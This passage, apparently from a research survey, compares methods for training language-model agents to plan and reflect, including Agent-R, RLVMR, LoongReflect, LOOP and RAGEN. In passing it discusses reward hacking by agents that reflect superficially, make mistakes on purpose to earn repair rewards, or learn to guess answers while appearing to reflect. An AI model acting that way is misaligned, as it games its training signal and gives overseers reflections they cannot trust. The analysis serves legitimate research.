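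In the original HiPER, Peng and colleagues penalized KEEP, and success rose from 76.6% to 95.3%. In STAC, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues turned that penalty off and mainly penalized early switching. Success also rose, though mostly with different models, and they did not test whether a well-chosen KEEP penalty would have worked as well in their setting. It seems that an agent trained only on task success can end up replanning too rarely or too often, and that the right correction depends on the model. All three designs also assume that an agent acts on the plan it has written or received, but their success rates do not establish that it does.

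## The case for teaching and rewarding reflection step by step

An agent with a plan still has to notice when a step has gone wrong and change course. Supporters of direct training in reflection doubt that agents will learn to do this well from success and failure alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVMR* that when reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, it often strengthens flawed or inefficient reasoning, because a successful attempt can contain plenty of it. They say the agent finds solutions without learning to reason coherently, and becomes brittle on new tasks.

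Suppose the mug agent searches a countertop, walks away, searches the same countertop again, and then finds the mug in a cabinet and completes the task. Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts would teach the agent to copy the second search too. GRPO is less crude because it compares attempts. If the agent repeats searches equally often in failed and successful attempts, the positive and negative updates roughly cancel, so it learns neither to repeat searches nor to stop repeating them. But in a group of four attempts, a useless habit can easily appear more often in the successes by chance, and GRPO would then reinforce it.

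Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed the copying problem in *Agent-R*. They fine-tuned a model on its own attempts that had earned a perfect score, and the trained agent tended to get stuck in loops. They attribute this to repeated or pointless actions in the middle of some of those attempts. An agent trained on repaired mistakes looped much less.

### Agent-R: splicing a failure onto a success

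To learn how to recover from mistakes, an agent needs examples that contain them. Expert demonstrations rarely include mistakes, and paying people to mark errors step by step is expensive. Agent-R builds the examples automatically from the agent's own attempts. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations from the same point and spends more time on the promising ones.

At each point, the model proposes four possible actions, and the search plays attempts out to the end to see what reward they earn. It then decides which situation $s$ to explore further by comparing scores:

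$$\text{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_p(s)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the average reward from that situation so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N_p(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation before it. Suppose the agent is holding a mug and the search has visited this situation ten times. It went to the coffee machine eight times, with an average reward of 0.6, and to the sink twice, with an average of 0.5. The scores are about 0.73 and 0.77, so the search tries the sink next even though its average is lower.

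The search leaves behind a tree of attempts that share a beginning and then diverge. In one branch, the agent carries the unwashed mug to the coffee machine, puts it in, and wanders between cabinets until its steps run out. In another, it goes from the countertop to the sink, washes the mug and then puts it in the machine. Agent-R combines the two as follows:

1. The model that made the attempts rereads the failed branch one action at a time. It labels each action good, bad or uncertain, giving its reasons first.
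2. The program cuts the failed branch just after the first action labeled bad.
3. It adds a short correction, such as "I took the wrong actions. I need to identify the right path."
4. It attaches the successful branch, starting from the point where the two diverged.

If the model flags carrying an unwashed mug to the coffee machine as the mistake, the spliced record makes sense. The agent takes the mug, walks to the machine, writes the correction, and then goes to the sink still holding the mug. But if the model flags a mistake only once the mug is in the machine, the record becomes inconsistent, because the successful branch continues with the agent going to the sink to wash a mug that is still in the machine. Yuan and colleagues say that cutting early reduces the risk of incoherent joins, but their method doesn't rule them out.

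They chose the first error the model can recognize, rather than the first error there is, so that the lesson matches the model's current ability. Supervised fine-tuning on a spliced record then raises

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{correction and good steps} \mid \text{task and bad steps})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the agent gives to the text. The mistake appears only as context, after the bar, so the agent learns how to respond to it without learning to make it.

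The researchers mixed these records with successful attempts and ordinary chat data, and ran the process for three rounds. In every round, an attempt counted as failed if its reward was below 0.2. To count as successful, it needed a reward above 0.5 in the first round, above 0.7 in the second, and a perfect score in the third. A stricter standard at the start would have left too few examples, because the untrained model rarely did anything perfectly.

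#### What the agents learned

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a text game about making Minecraft items from recipes. They compared Agent-R with ETO, an earlier method that trains on pairs of good and bad attempts but includes no examples of repair. They also tried direct revision, a simpler form of splicing that keeps the whole failed attempt and adds the correction and the successful steps at the end.

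They then tested recovery separately. They took attempts in which the untrained model had scored zero, cut each one off at a random step, and had other agents continue from there. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the three environments.

| Agent | Starting from the beginning | Continuing a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 45.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ETO | 65.1 | 13.1 |
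| Llama 3.1 8B with direct revision | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

On ScienceWorld, Agent-R averaged a little higher than ETO when the agents started from the beginning (70.2 against 67.6) and far higher when they started from a failed attempt (48.8 against 3.5). Agents fine-tuned only on perfect attempts also recovered poorly, averaging 10.8 when the training attempts were the model's own and 8.3 when GPT-4o had produced them. These results strongly support the claim that agents can get good at a task without getting good at recovering from failure.

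The recovery test somewhat favors Agent-R. The failed attempts came from the same untrained model that produced Agent-R's first batch of failures, so Agent-R was continuing records much like those it had trained on. The untrained model had also failed these tasks completely, so every agent's score probably fell partly because the tasks were harder.

Cutting the failure early seems to help, but by less than the gap of about 8 points in the table, which covers agents trained on all three environments at once. When the researchers trained a separate agent for each environment, direct revision averaged 65.1 and Agent-R 68.0, a gap of about 3 points.

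Training also led the model to label actions bad earlier in failed attempts. Before training, the first action it labeled bad came 8 to 12 actions in, depending on the environment. After two rounds, it came about 3 to 5 actions in. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign of better error detection. They may be right, but a model that had only become more inclined to label actions bad would produce the same numbers.

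#### Reflection without a diagnosis

The corrections in Agent-R are generic and don't mention any specific object or mistake. Yuan and colleagues wrote ten by hand, including "My judgment was incorrect. I need to rethink it," and the program picks one at random for each record. The agent therefore learns when to stop and do something different, but gets no practice at explaining what went wrong.

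Agent-R presents one ScienceWorld record as an example of successful correction. In it, the agent opens the door to the kitchen, writes that it took the wrong steps, waits for a turn, and then walks into the kitchen. Opening the door was not a mistake. The agent may have been referring to an earlier error, but as it stands the reflection is false and wasted a turn. Agent-R shows that training on repairs can improve recovery a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent understands its mistakes.

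*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) adds explanations to an expert's demonstrations. The agent tries other actions at the same points and observes what happens. It then writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. For example, if the expert washes the mug first, the agent might try putting it straight into the coffee machine and find that the task doesn't end. Its explanation could then be that the machine works with a dirty mug, but the task requires a clean one.

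In tests across eight environments, the method consistently outperformed plain imitation of the expert. It needs no reward, which is useful on websites and other systems that don't report whether a task succeeded. But the model is given the action to defend before it writes its justification, so it can produce a plausible one without finding the real reason. The method also mainly teaches the agent to choose good actions, while Agent-R focuses more directly on what to do after a bad one.

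### RLVMR: paying for reflection by rule

Examples can show an agent how to repair a mistake, but they can't cover every mistake it will make. RLVMR (reinforcement learning with verifiable meta-reasoning rewards) therefore rewards good reasoning steps while the agent practices. Meta-reasoning means reasoning about how the task is going. The agent tags each step as planning, exploration, reflection or monitoring, and a program applies a rule to decide whether the step earns a reward, so no second language model has to judge the text.

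The agent can only be rewarded for the tags once it uses them, so training begins with a "cold start", supervised fine-tuning on tagged examples. Reinforcement learning follows, using both the rule-based rewards and the outcome reward. Like GRPO, this stage doesn't use a critic.

For the mug task, training could reward an exploration step if it takes the agent somewhere new, a planning step if the attempt goes on to succeed, and a reflection if it follows a failed action and the agent's next action is a valid alternative. A program can check all of these conditions from the record of the attempt.

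A simple weighted average shows what the extra rewards can do for credit assignment:

$$A_t = w\,A^{\text{outcome}} + (1-w)\,A_t^{\text{step}}$$

The first term is the same for every step of an attempt, as in GRPO, and the second depends on how well each step did under the rules. Suppose both terms have a weight of one half, and a successful attempt has an outcome advantage of +1. A useful reflection with a step advantage of +1 then gets a total of +1, while a pointless return to the same countertop with a step advantage of −1 gets 0, so the agent is no longer rewarded for it. In a failed attempt with an outcome advantage of −1, the same useful reflection would get 0 instead of the −1 it would get from the outcome alone.

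On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, an RLVMR agent with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest set of unseen tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report far fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. We would expect these changes if the rules worked as intended. They matter more to the argument than the success rate, which also depends on the cold start and the outcome reward.

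But an agent may not need rewards for reflection to get these benefits. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes repeated actions that reveal nothing new. Over 128 attempts at ALFWorld tasks, its agent visited more places in fewer steps than the comparison agent and was more likely to follow an invalid action with a valid one. This is a weak measure of recovery, since a valid action can still be useless, and the agent was no better at avoiding invalid actions. Still, the results suggest that part of what looks like better reflection may come from discouraging repetition.

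Rewards for explicit reasoning steps have also helped outside agent tasks. In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between steps such as critique and refinement while solving reasoning problems. Across six benchmarks, Llama 3.2 1B scored about 8 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and Llama 3.1 8B about 7 points higher. The method also rewards length and restarts attempts from key points, so the gain can't all be credited to choosing the steps.

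### The danger of empty reflection

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LOONGREFLECT*, object to giving reflection its own reward because they argue it invites reward hacking, where the agent reflects too often or too superficially to earn the reward, whether or not that helps with the task. But they think an outcome reward alone gives the agent too little to learn from, because of the credit assignment problem.

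The objection is decisive against rewarding an agent merely for producing a reflection. It applies less to RLVMR, whose rules reward actions that contribute to solving the problem. If a reflection doesn't change what the agent does, a well-designed rule gives it no reward. The fall in redundant actions is also some evidence that the agent wasn't padding its attempts to collect rewards.

The rules are a weaker defense against superficial reflection. A program can check that the agent went to the sink after "Nothing happens", but it can't easily check whether the reflection in between was true. One of Agent-R's stock corrections would get the same reward as an accurate diagnosis if the same action followed. This may not matter if we only want an agent that recovers, but it matters a lot if someone plans to read the reflections to find out what went wrong.

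An agent might also make mistakes on purpose to repair them. It could try to wash the mug at the countertop, reflect on the failure, go to the sink and still complete the task. The outcome reward wouldn't discourage this, because the attempt succeeds either way. This is the milestone-farming problem again, and similar defenses would apply.

Silent failures are harder to handle. A program can spot a "Nothing happens" reply without understanding the task, but putting a dirty mug in the coffee machine doesn't produce that reply. A rule that applies only after a failed action never rewards the agent for noticing this mistake, where reflection would help most. The designer could write a special rule for dirty mugs, but that requires anticipating the error, and a customer-service agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

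### LoongReflect: a teacher that receives the outcome

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use a teacher instead of a reward to train reflection. In their view, the difficulty is that the agent has to judge its progress partway through an attempt, while the value of that judgment depends on how the attempt ends. A teacher that receives the full record and the result can give better guidance on whether the agent should have continued.

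LoongReflect is an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and many questions need several searches. It also has two control actions. It can "reflect", which means reviewing the evidence so far and any problems with it, or "backtrack", which means abandoning its current line of inquiry and returning to an earlier point. The software removes the abandoned steps from the agent's context and leaves a short lesson in their place, so the old mistake no longer influences later steps.

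In one example, the question asks when the mother of Joanna of Aragon died. The agent finds that her mother was Martha of Armagnac, her father's first wife, but then looks up his second wife, Yolande of Bar, and finds that she died in 1431. This is a silent failure, which the agent catches in its reflection. It notes that it has drifted from "Joanna's mother" to "a wife of Joanna's father", and that the date is correct but belongs to the wrong woman. It then returns to the evidence about Martha and finds the right date, October 23, 1378.

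Backtracking is easier here than in many agent tasks, because reading about the wrong queen doesn't change the environment. An agent that acts on the world would also need to undo its action. If it had put a dirty mug in a coffee machine, for example, deleting the record of that step would leave the mug there, so the lesson left in its context would have to mention that the mug still needed to be removed.

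#### Learning from the teacher

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 600 examples from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Whenever Qwen3-32B gave a wrong answer with time remaining, the program replaced the answer with a reflection and a backtrack, then let the model continue. Qwen3-32B had access to the correct answer when it wrote these reflections but was told not to reveal it. The researchers kept only the longer successful attempts that contained a reflection and answered questions that an earlier search agent, Search-R1, had failed to answer.

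Reinforcement learning then combines an outcome reward with supervision from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the agent. The teacher receives the question, every branch of the attempt including the abandoned ones, whether the final answer was right, and a structured hint. The hint lists the verified evidence, the earliest serious problem, the best point to return to, whether to continue or backtrack, and a lesson for the next try.

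The program replaces every mention of the correct answer with a neutral marker. Without this masking, the teacher could favor reflections that name the answer, and the agent would learn to guess answers while appearing to reflect. The teacher can still use the fact that an attempt failed, but it has to connect the failure to something in the record.

The teacher doesn't write a better reflection for the agent to copy. It goes through the reflection that the agent already wrote and gives its own probability for each token. If the agent gave a token probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

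$$\min\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1 - \ln\frac{q}{p},\; 10\right)$$

The loss is zero when the agent and the teacher give an action the same probability. Suppose the agent backtracked, and had given that choice a probability of 0.5. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.21, and training makes the agent more likely to backtrack in that situation. If the teacher's probability is 0.1, the loss is about 0.81, and training makes the agent less likely to backtrack. The cap of 10 stops a single extreme disagreement from dominating the update.

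This loss applies only to tokens inside the agent's reflect and backtrack actions. The teacher can therefore influence the agent's searches and answers only indirectly, through the shared weights. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a similar restriction for research agents, with training updates covering only the agent's decisions about how to proceed, about 26% of the text it produced. In a blind comparison of 400 matched pairs of attempts, a language model more often judged that the trained agent pursued unresolved uncertainties.

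Using the outcome as a hint has a drawback, because the agent won't have it when working alone. In a failed attempt, the teacher may favor backtracking at a point where the available evidence gave no reason for doubt. Over many questions, such cases should average out, leaving the agent more inclined to backtrack in the kinds of situation that often end badly. But the agent could also learn the teacher's confident tone without having the information that justified it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome may shape the style of the diagnoses.

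#### Correcting the teacher with outcomes

A teacher can recommend reflections that sound sensible but don't help. LoongReflect therefore also uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It applies GRPO only to the steps still in the agent's context at the end. If the agent tries a wrong approach, backtracks and then succeeds, the wrong approach isn't rewarded. This removes one of the main problems with plain GRPO, at least for mistakes the agent notices and abandons.

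The two kinds of training can pull in different directions. Let $g_f$ be the change suggested by the teacher and $g_s$ the change suggested by the outcomes. The program first makes three trial updates using the teacher alone, then works out what the outcomes suggest from that new position. If the two changes conflict, meaning that $g_f \cdot g_s$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the teacher's change:

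$$g_f' = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's signal gives a change of $(2, -1)$ while the outcomes give $(0, 1)$. The changes to the second weight have opposite signs. The outcomes take precedence in such conflicts, so the teacher's change becomes $(2, 0)$. The program returns to the original weights and applies both changes, for a total of $(2, 1)$.

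This correction applies to the update as a whole, which combines 32 attempts at eight questions. It doesn't establish whether any particular reflection was useful. Bad advice can go uncorrected if it doesn't conflict with the overall direction of the outcomes.

#### How well it works

The researchers tested LoongReflect on seven sets of questions, two of them from the same sources as the training data. The table gives average F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Search-R1 and AgenticRAG-R1 are rival search agents that also use reinforcement learning.

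| Agent | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 30.2 | 34.1 |
| AgenticRAG-R1 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| LoongReflect's starting model, untrained | 30.3 | 37.7 |
| LoongReflect after supervised fine-tuning | 34.8 | 41.3 |
| LoongReflect after all training | 46.2 | 49.2 |

LoongReflect beat AgenticRAG-R1, the strongest rival, by about 12.6 points at both model sizes. But the untrained 7B model also scored higher than the trained rival. It presumably had LoongReflect's search tools and control actions, since the same model scored only 23.3 without any search. So some of the lead over other agents seems to come from those tools and actions. LoongReflect's own training added 15.8 points for the smaller model and 11.5 for the larger one, and these gains are easier to interpret than the lead over other agents.

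The smaller agent also did slightly better than AgenticRAG-R1 on mathematics problems, where there is nothing to search for, scoring 56.0 against 54.8 on one set and 82.4 against 80.6 on another. Differences this small are hard to interpret because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report only one training run for each model, and they say repeated runs are still needed.

They also removed one part of the method at a time, using the 3B model:

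| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 46.2 |
| Without the correction for conflicts | 41.2 |
| Without the teacher | 40.5 |
| Without the outcome reward | 39.1 |
| Without backtracking | 33.1 |
| Without reflection | 30.8 |

Reflection and backtracking matter most. Without reflection, the agent does about as well as the untrained model. Backtracking contributes almost as much as reflection, which fits the earlier finding that an agent can write a correct reflection and then fail to act on it. The software helps the agent act on its reflection by removing the abandoned steps from the context.

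The evidence for the teacher is more mixed. Removing it lowers the average score by 5.6 points, but the agent trained on outcomes alone still scores about 7 points above AgenticRAG-R1. It also beats the complete method on two of the seven question sets, by 63.3 to 55.4 on one. Once an agent has learned from examples how to reflect and has a way to act on its reflections, it can learn a good deal from an outcome reward about when to use them.

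## The case for rewarding only task success

Some researchers would reward only task success, without LoongReflect's teacher or its worked examples. Planning and reflection are worth rewarding only if they help an agent succeed. If they do, attempts that contain them will succeed more often, so rewarding success will lead the agent to plan and reflect more.

A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that at some point in a task the agent checks its work with probability $q$. It then succeeds with probability $p_1$ if it checks and $p_0$ if it doesn't. If training adjusts $q$ through its log-odds $\theta$, the usual way to adjust a probability, then the push on checking is

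$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,P(\text{success}) = q\,(1-q)\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

The push is positive when checking helps and negative when it hurts, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance whether checking helps. But the push also depends on $q$. If the agent checks 30% of the time, and checking raises its chance of success from 40% to 60%, the push is 0.042. If it checks once in a thousand attempts, the push is about 0.0002, and if it never checks, the push is zero. Outcome rewards can therefore strengthen a habit the agent already has, but they do very little to establish a new one.

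### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

The claim that self-checking emerges from outcome rewards goes back to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what a model could discover, so they started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems, rewarding correct answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers also avoided scoring the reasoning with a second model because they had found that this encourages reward hacking in large training runs.

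The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Partway through training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back over its steps.

DeepSeek also found some evidence that prescribing how a model reasons can hurt its performance. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when training the later DeepSeek-R1. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. The evidence from agents is mixed. HiPER's sub-goal format slightly lowered GRPO's score on ALFWorld but raised PPO's by 13 points.

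DeepSeek started DeepSeek-R1's training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, rather than relying on outcomes alone. R1-Zero's results come from problems that a model answers in a single response, without acting on an environment.

### What base models already do

Later work found that models reflected even before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models flawed reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could sometimes correct it, even well before any reinforcement learning. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a small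 base model also reflected unprompted, though far less often than a version fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether outcome rewards can create a habit of reflection in models that lack it. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models began to use the word at a meaningful rate. Similar phrases, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not take its place. The result shows that problem-solving can improve greatly without visible reflection, though the other 17 models may have checked their work without using any of these words.

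Outcome training sometimes improved the habit where it already existed. OLMo-3, an open model, started using "wait" after a late stage of pre-training that included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its use from 4.9 to 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. To test whether the word still signaled a real problem, Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error. Reinforcement learning raised the share of flawed solutions followed by "wait" from 47% to 74%, and the share of correct ones from 20% to 25%. The model became better at noticing errors but also raised more false alarms.

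Outcome training can also remove the habit. The same researchers fine-tuned a small model on solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait," then trained it with GRPO. Its use of the word fell from 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens to zero in 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The calculation above would predict this if writing the added words made a correct answer less likely, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

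### LOOP: learning to be careful from test results

The best evidence from agents comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), in which Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that could already follow instructions, to operate AppWorld's simulated apps. They used only 24 scenarios, each with three versions. The reward was the share of AppWorld's tests that passed at the end of an attempt, so an agent could earn partial credit for its results but nothing for its plans or reflections.

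Their algorithm, LOOP, makes six attempts at each task and compares each attempt with the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} R_i$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and $K$ is the number of attempts. LOOP needs no critic. It applies PPO's clipping rule to each token separately, so it can safely reuse the same attempts for several updates.

Unlike GRPO, LOOP doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose five attempts score 0.9 and the sixth scores 1.0. GRPO gives the sixth an advantage of about 2.24, the same as it would give a single complete success among five complete failures. LOOP gives 0.1 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so small differences in reward have less influence. Adding GRPO's division to LOOP lowered its score on the normal test from 71.3% to 61.9%.

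The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The challenge test includes apps that the agent did not encounter in training.

| Agent | Normal test | Challenge test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, no extra training | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful attempts | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| OpenAI o1, no extra training | 61.9 | 36.7 |
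| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also compared the agent's behavior before and after training, on tasks they had kept out of the training set:

| Behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Assuming" and related words, per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| The word "dummy", usually for a made-up password or similar value, per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| Looking up documentation, per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
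| Errors when running code, per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Frequency of giving up after a failed call to an app | 0.23 | 0.076 |

Training produced the changes that a designer of reflection rewards would hope for, without rewarding them directly. The word counts are the weakest evidence, because an agent can stop writing "assuming" and still make assumptions. But the agent's actions changed too. In one task, the agent had to send payment reminders to the user's roommates. The untrained model guessed who they were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained agent looked them up in the phone app.

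Reminding the wrong people doesn't trigger an error message, and the agent learned to prevent this mistake rather than catch it afterwards. The agent also gave up less often, which shows that it recovered better, but only from errors that the software reports. The LOOP results therefore show that outcome rewards can make an agent more careful and persistent, but they give less evidence about whether it can find a mistake that the software doesn't report. The researchers also didn't compare LOOP with a method that rewards reflection, which might have done better.

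### RAGEN: when the reasoning fades

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments:

- Bandit, a single choice between two options with different risks and payoffs
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a bad push can be impossible to undo
- Frozen Lake, a walk across a slippery grid where moves can go astray
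- WebShop, the simulated online store

The agents wrote their reasoning before each action. Training used PPO or GRPO, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers and no reward for good reasoning.

In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Their initially varied reasoning settled into fixed phrases that they repeated whatever the situation, a pattern the researchers call the Echo Trap. The spread of rewards between attempts at the same task often fell before the collapse. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped at update 40 and the average reward collapsed at update 90. When attempts become alike, their rewards do too, so the agent can learn little from comparing them.

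The main remedy was to train only on the tasks where rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The full method, StarPO-S, keeps only the top quarter. It also allows larger updates in favor of successful actions and drops the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

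Stabilizing training didn't stop the agent's reasoning from getting shorter. In Sokoban, its average length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards reinforce lucky trial and error as much as sound reasoning. They found attempts that earned high rewards even though the agent's reasoning described things that weren't there. This supports the objection in *RLVMR* that rewarding only success can strengthen flawed reasoning.

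A supporter of outcome rewards could argue from the same results that losing most of its reasoning did the agent little harm in Sokoban, because the reasoning wasn't helping there. Agents trained to reason did better than agents trained without reasoning on new Bandit problems, by 100% to 81%. In Sokoban the two scored almost the same (21.5% and 20.7%), and on a version with unfamiliar symbols the agents trained to reason did worse (18.8% against 26.2%). The agent also kept more of its reasoning in a version of Bandit where the obvious choice was wrong. But these models had half a billion parameters and failed nearly four Sokoban puzzles in five. Their reasoning may have been useless because the models were weak, and training on outcomes didn't improve it.

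#### The same reasoning for every task

A follow-up, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a form of collapse that is harder to notice. An agent might write "I should find the object, prepare it and finish the task" in a dozen different ways for the mug task, and then write the same dozen sentences for every other task. Its reasoning looks varied but has nothing to do with the task. The researchers call this template collapse, and they describe it with an identity from information theory:

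$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the total variety in the agent's reasoning $Z$, $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety for a given input $X$, and $I(X;Z)$ is how much information the reasoning carries about the input. Researchers often monitor training by tracking $H(Z \mid X)$, which can stay high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero.

The researchers estimate $I(X;Z)$ by using the model's own probabilities to guess which task in the batch a piece of reasoning came from. With 64 tasks, random guesses would be right 1.6% of the time, and the model-based guesses are about that accurate when an agent's reasoning has collapsed. In their experiments, this measure fell well before task performance did. Across training runs, one version of it had a correlation of 0.39 with final success, while measures of variety had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. That correlation is strong enough to help spot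 trouble but too weak to establish that any particular agent reasons well.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, but training still includes terms that keep the model's outputs varied and the model close to its original version. Those terms act the same way on every task, so they gradually erase the differences in its reasoning. The remedy is again to drop tasks whose rewards vary little. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in Frozen Lake. It helped less elsewhere, and with GRPO it lowered the Frozen Lake score by 3 points. When moves in Frozen Lake became mostly random, the benefit disappeared, because variation in reward then reflected luck.

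Both remedies can reduce the collapse without rewarding the agent's reasoning or reflection, so much of the collapse seems to come from how researchers run outcome training. This supports the case for outcome rewards, although an agent's reasoning can be specific to its task and still be wrong.

### Getting better at tasks without getting better at checking

Two 2026 studies cited in *ReflectPO* present a harder problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. One version was rewarded for solving problems, and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were correct. The second version judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

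For the smallest model, learning to solve problems did not make it better at judging its own answers. The researchers also tested all three model sizes on solutions written by another model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

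Training in the other direction worked much better. Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens when trained to check as when trained to solve. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave it partial solutions with planted mistakes, the version trained to check recovered more often than the version trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best average, 40.3%.

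The gap differs between model sizes. Learning to solve problems improved the 7B model's checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to check. Larger models might get more of this ability from outcome rewards, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the study covers only mathematics.

The second study, *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), tests tool use, which is closer to what agents do. It gave 12 models 968 conversations with planted errors. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They did much worse when they had to find and repair their own mistakes than when they criticized someone else's conversation. This shows that self-checking lags behind other abilities, but the study compares finished models, so it can't show which kind of training causes the gap. *ReflectPO*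 provides more direct evidence, since outcome training reduced an 8-billion-parameter agent's errors but left its rate of recovery largely unchanged.

An agent can finish just as many tasks by avoiding errors as by repairing them, so it gets the same outcome reward either way, and avoiding errors may be easier to learn. As errors become rarer, the agent also gets less practice at repairing them, which matters when it meets an unfamiliar situation and starts making mistakes again.

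These findings make a strong case for starting with outcome rewards, which can make an agent more careful and strengthen useful checks it already makes. But the claim that they will produce self-checking wherever it would help looks too strong, at least for the small models in most of these studies. Supporters could respond by changing the tasks instead of the reward. If some attempts began with a dirty mug already in the coffee machine, only an agent that noticed and fixed the mistake would succeed. The reward would still depend only on the outcome, but someone would have to choose which mistakes to plant.

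## The case for rewarding a reflection by what follows it

One way to reward self-checking is to plant mistakes in the tasks. Another is to leave the tasks unchanged and reward each reflection according to how well the agent does next. The agent fails, writes a reflection, and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the new attempt goes better, the reflection receives a reward.

The attraction of rewarding a reflection by the result of the next attempt is that nobody has to define a good reflection, as the designers of RLVMR's rules did. "I never washed the mug" earns a reward because the next attempt ends with a clean mug in the machine, and a fluent reflection that leads to the same failure earns nothing. Reflexion already used this cycle of failing, reflecting and retrying, but it did not update the model's weights, so the agent never got better at writing reflections.

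### Retroformer: a reward for improvement

Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, turned the cycle into a training method with two models. The actor, GPT-3 or GPT-4, does the task, and its weights never change. A much smaller model with 7 billion parameters reads the failed attempt and writes a reflection, which goes into the actor's prompt for the next attempt. If attempt $i$ earned a total reward of $G_i$, the reflection written after it earns

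$$r = G_{i+1} - G_i$$

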